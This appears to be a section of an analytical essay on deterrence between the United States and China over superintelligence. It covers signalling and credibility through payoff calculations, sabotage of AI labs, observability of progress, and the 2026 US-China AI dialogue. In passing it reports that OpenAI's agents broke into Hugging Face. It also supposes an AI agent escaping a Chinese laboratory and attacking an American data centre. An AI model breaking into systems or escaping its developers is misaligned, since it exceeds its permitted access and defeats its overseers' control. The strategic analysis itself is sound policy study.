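Weaker states that were already at war have attacked sensitive targets in stronger countries. In 1991, while a far stronger coalition was bombing Iraq, Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged Russian strategic bombers at their bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Because both attackers were already at war, they had much less reason to fear starting one. This supports Delaney's view that sabotage would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

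## How each side judges the other's stakes

Past crises are hard to interpret partly because historians cannot see how much each government cared about the outcome. Governments in a crisis have the same problem when judging their rivals. A trailing power's fear of subordination, however strong, will restrain the leader only if the leader believes it is real.

### Why both sides exaggerate

Suppose Anna tells Ben that she would sooner go bankrupt than lose the use of her garage. She would say this if it were true, but she would also say it if she were planning to move house in the spring, because she loses nothing by saying it and it might stop the wall. Ben knows this, so he learns almost nothing from her claim, even if she means it.

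In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that governments have the same difficulty. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. They may fail to find one because each side knows its own willingness to take risks better than the other does, and can get better terms by exaggerating it.

A government sometimes gains more by hiding the truth than by revealing it. One of Fearon's examples is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Japan could have shown Russia's leaders why they might lose, but that would have helped them prepare. A trailing power that proved it could get inside an American laboratory's network would show the laboratory which vulnerability to fix. The leader may want to hide how close it is to superintelligence, because a rival that doesn't know may not attack in time. In an AI dispute, the trailing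 power therefore has reason to overstate its fears, the leader has reason to understate its progress, and both have reason to overstate their determination.

Officials can misread a rival even when the evidence is not meant to deceive them. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described how officials fit new information to what they already believe, imagine that a rival is more united and calculating than it is, and underestimate how threatening they look themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the remark to argue that no state can base its security on the hope that the AI companies are wrong. A Chinese analyst might mistake the remark for American government policy.

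### How sure the leader has to be

Suppose the leader does not know whether its rival is desperate or bluffing. As in the worked example, the leader gets 60 if the rival gives way, −10 if it stops and −100 in a nuclear war. A bluffing rival gives way as soon as it sees the leader carry on. A desperate one does not, and the leader then faces an even chance of war or of having to back down, which is worth −55 on average. If q is the probability that the rival is desperate, carrying on is worth

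60(1 − q) − 55q = 60 − 115q

Stopping is worth −10. The leader should therefore carry on unless q is above 70/115, or about 61 per cent.

So a trailing power can be desperate and still fail to deter the leader. If the leader puts q at 40 per cent, it expects to gain 14 by carrying on, and it will discover its mistake only once the crisis has begun. A leader that expects its rival to overtake it during a pause is even harder to convince. If it would lose 70 instead of 10 by stopping, it should carry on unless q is above about 90 per cent.

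Delaney's estimates imply a 42 per cent chance that China would both fear disempowerment and attack if the United States alone were developing superintelligence. A leader with the original payoffs would continue development if it accepted this figure. It would have even less reason to stop if it expected the attack to be limited to hacking, because war would then be less likely.

A verbal threat does little to convince the leader that its rival is desperate. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is desperate, and a desperate rival would certainly threaten sabotage. If a bluffer would certainly do so too, the leader's estimate stays at 50 per cent. If a bluffer would do so only half the time, a threat raises the estimate to 67 per cent, and the leader stops. But once threats work, every bluffer has a reason to make them, so a threat no longer raises the leader's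 estimate.

The trailing power could instead send a signal too damaging for a bluffer to send. In the worked example, a trailing power that thinks it can catch up gets 10 if the leader stops and −30 if it gives way, so it would accept a loss of up to 40 to make the leader stop. A desperate one also gets 10 if the leader stops, but if the leader carries on, it has an even chance of 10 or −100, which averages −45, so it would accept a loss of up to 55. Only a desperate power would send a signal that meant losing between 40 and 55. But 40 is two fifths of the loss from a nuclear war, and few governments would accept that much damage to be believed.

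Signals that are easier to fake can still shift the leader's estimate of the chance that its rival is desperate. If a desperate rival would take some step nine times in ten, and a bluffer three times in ten, seeing it raises the estimate from 50 to 75 per cent. If a bluffer would take it six times in ten, the estimate rises only to 60 per cent, just too low to make the leader stop.

### What each side can observe

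*The Logic of Images in International Relations* (Jervis, 1970) distinguishes signals, which a government sends on purpose and can use to lie, from indices, behaviour that observers think is too closely tied to the truth to fake. Most of the available evidence about AI is somewhere in between.

| Evidence | What it may reveal | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and chip purchases | How much a country is willing to give up for AI | Companies buy chips to make money, and export controls limit what China can buy |
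| Official doctrine | Which goals officials have agreed on | Officials also write it to encourage their own companies, and may revise it slowly |
| Private warnings | What a government fears when it is not performing for the public | They cost little and are easy to deny |
| Costly preparations | Whether a government is getting ready to fight | The same missiles and hackers would be useful in a war over Taiwan |
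| Restraint that costs something | Whether a government fears its rival's dominance more than it wants its own | The rival may think technical trouble was the real reason |

Sincere private warnings can fail. On 3 October 1950, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene in the Korean War if American troops crossed into the North. Many officials in Washington thought this was a bluff, partly because they distrusted the ambassador. The Americans crossed, and Chinese troops entered Korea later that month.

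Restraint that requires a sacrifice would be stronger evidence. If China stopped training its most advanced models and then demanded that the United States do the same, it would give up its chance to take the lead. A government using the demand only to catch up would be unlikely to do this. The leader's restraint is also informative, but it raises the problem of whether a promise would hold after a shift in power.

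### What Beijing appears to believe

China's 2017 development plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but much of the country's AI policy is about using the technology throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and Beijing's policy priorities have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress.

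CNAS used four "lenses" to examine whether China is pursuing AGI and concluded that its approach is a messy, still-developing mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities. But it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and CNAS thinks it may never become one.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. His statement is evidence that influential people in China take the idea seriously, but a company can pursue superintelligence for profit even if its government is unwilling to fight over it.

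China's chip purchases are harder to interpret. In November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was trying to build up its own chip industry and was probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence to settle the balance of power within two years would presumably buy every chip it could get, but one that expected a longer contest might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on an American supplier.

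When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he presented AI as a danger that the two countries should manage together. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that he wanted closer communication on AI's security risks and wanted AI always to remain under human control. He spoke of avoiding major setbacks in relations when discussing Taiwan. An American official reading this account would learn that Beijing attaches its warnings to Taiwan rather than to American training runs.

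This behaviour makes it hard for China to credibly claim today that it would risk a war over superintelligence. Suppose an American official initially sees a 50 per cent chance that China is desperate, and thinks that a desperate China would behave this calmly three times in ten and a comfortable China nine times in ten. The official should then lower that estimate to 25 per cent, far below the 61 per cent at which the leader would stop.

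Hendrycks and Khoja would object that this underrates Chinese officials. They argue that many American security analysts understand the strategic importance of AI, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. They add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, or military hackers to prepare attacks on its data centres, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. This may well be right, but it makes the preparations weaker evidence of desperation. If hackers would prepare an attack anyway, the leading power learns nothing about Chinese leaders' fears by discovering one.

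Beijing's calm may still poorly predict what it would do later. Its leaders could change their minds after a single alarming demonstration, and the timing problem means they might do so only when the leading power was close to superintelligence. They would then have to convince Washington quickly that they were serious, despite years of relaxed behaviour. A trailing power that expects to need a threat later therefore has a reason to show concern early, even if this reveals how much it fears being behind.

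### What Washington appears to believe

Trump has said that beating China matters most in the AI race, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

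But the United States also licenses the sale of H200s to its main rival. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That strategy makes sense in a long commercial rivalry, but much less if a few months' lead could decide who dominates the world. Trump has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). If he doubts that AI could be powerful enough to do that, he may also doubt that it could make one country supreme.

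After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Bessent blamed the company's management, not the agents, and said that laboratories could slow their research at any time (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, 2026). He was talking about responsibility for accidents, not concessions to China. Still, a Chinese analyst might also find this remark revealing, because an official who thought any delay would be disastrous would be unlikely to say it so casually.

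A Chinese observer could therefore conclude that Washington values its lead but does not yet treat it as a matter of survival. Other evidence suggests the opposite, but some of it is easy to misread. For example, the Chinese news site 观察者网 expressed astonishment in its headline that an American think tank was proposing to attack Chinese data centres, although Stokes had only asked officials to study the option. Someone who read only the headline might think the United States was much closer to fighting over AI than it is.

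If the Chinese government overestimated American resolve, it might give up on sabotage because it expected a violent response, or it might decide that an American attack was coming and that it should act first. Jervis's work suggests that the choice would depend on what Chinese officials already thought of the United States.

### Whether a rival could see superintelligence coming

Each side's stakes also depend on how close the leader is to superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on rivals monitoring one another's progress, and that they are likely to do it badly.

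Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to track, but they may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones. Its developers partly credited better algorithms. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Satellite photographs of every data centre in China would not have revealed what DeepSeek had done. Arnold therefore wants intelligence agencies to follow new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning efficiently from data, as well as the supply of talent and energy.

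A breakthrough could also happen too quickly for spies to report it, and in any of many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks spying is easier for China for now, because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer legal limits. Chinese companies partly offset this advantage by publishing many of their models. The trailing power may therefore know much more about the leader's technology than the leader knows about the trailing power's fears.

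Spying can make a crisis worse because a laboratory that finds an intruder in its network may not know whether the intruder is measuring its progress, stealing its research or preparing to sabotage it. Governments also have a reason to plant false information that makes them look less advanced than they are, and Arnold thinks advanced AI could make such campaigns especially effective.

These problems could lead to two kinds of mistake. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States thinks it is racing to superintelligence. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival is making a dash for superintelligence, and that spies detect a real dash nine times in ten but raise a false alarm in one in ten years without one. Only about a third of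 their alarms would be genuine.

A government could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real dash. If it expected permanent subordination to follow, it might think this worse than attacking by mistake. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side considers striking first because it expects the other to attack at the first suspicion of a breakthrough.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause premature attacks, but they say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They recommend checking where chips are located and using AI to help inspect data centres. They argue that states will accept such measures only if they have a strong reason to, and that the threat of sabotage provides one.

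This answers the charge that MAIM created the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would work. Both sides can keep racing with only partial knowledge of each other's progress. A threat to attack at a particular point, however, requires the attacker to know when the leader has reached it, and the leader to believe that the attacker will know. CNAS also thinks Washington needs a better way to track the resources going into AGI and the performance of leading systems, which suggests that the necessary tools do not yet exist.

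Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. They note that no rival appears to want to find out how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke an American nuclear response. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid, while a laboratory could automate its research without anyone outside knowing. An ambiguous threat against automated research would therefore leave the rival unsure both where the line was and whether the leader had crossed it.

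If communication fails, they think that a small act of sabotage could warn the leader that it has gone too far. If the leader then refused inspections and hardened its data centres, that would be evidence that it was seeking dominance, but it could equally be evidence that it had just been attacked and wanted to prevent another attack. The saboteur would be most likely to draw the first conclusion if it already distrusted the leader.

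### The "super intelligence" dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these problems directly. After Trump and Xi talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026, they told their officials to set up a channel for further discussions. China's commerce ministry announced that the first dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue. Bessent said he wanted both sides to agree on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and hackers who do not work for any state.

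Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

In their announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so its use does not mean that either government expects AI to outperform people at nearly everything. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but it does not appear in the Chinese announcement.

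Berkowitz pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed settling this in the next round. The two sides would define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree which incidents they must report, how fast, and what would happen if one side failed to. The commentary argued that without such reports nobody could build a record of cases and learn how the risks were changing. These concerns are about accidents, and the commentary did not propose limits on how far ahead either country could get.

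The channel might prevent some misjudgments. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked an American data centre, Beijing could quickly deny ordering the attack and provide logs as evidence. The logs would be more convincing than the denial, since a saboteur would deny responsibility too. But even a perfect exchange of incident reports would not show how much risk either government would accept over superintelligence.

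Talks on AI safety may be more revealing. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued such talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can read that argument too, which gives Chinese negotiators a reason to disclose as little as possible.

The governments had scheduled the next round for November. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, AsiaOne reported, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without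 a person's involvement. He added that this had nothing to do with US-China competition. The agreement leaves both countries free to develop AI as fast as they can.

It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in Shenzhen, and Bessent's reported remarks after the trip do not mention one. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month. The caption accompanied Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would give each government something to check in the other country's laboratories. But a company that used its best system only to speed up its own research might never release it, and a trailing power would have most reason to fear that kind of system.
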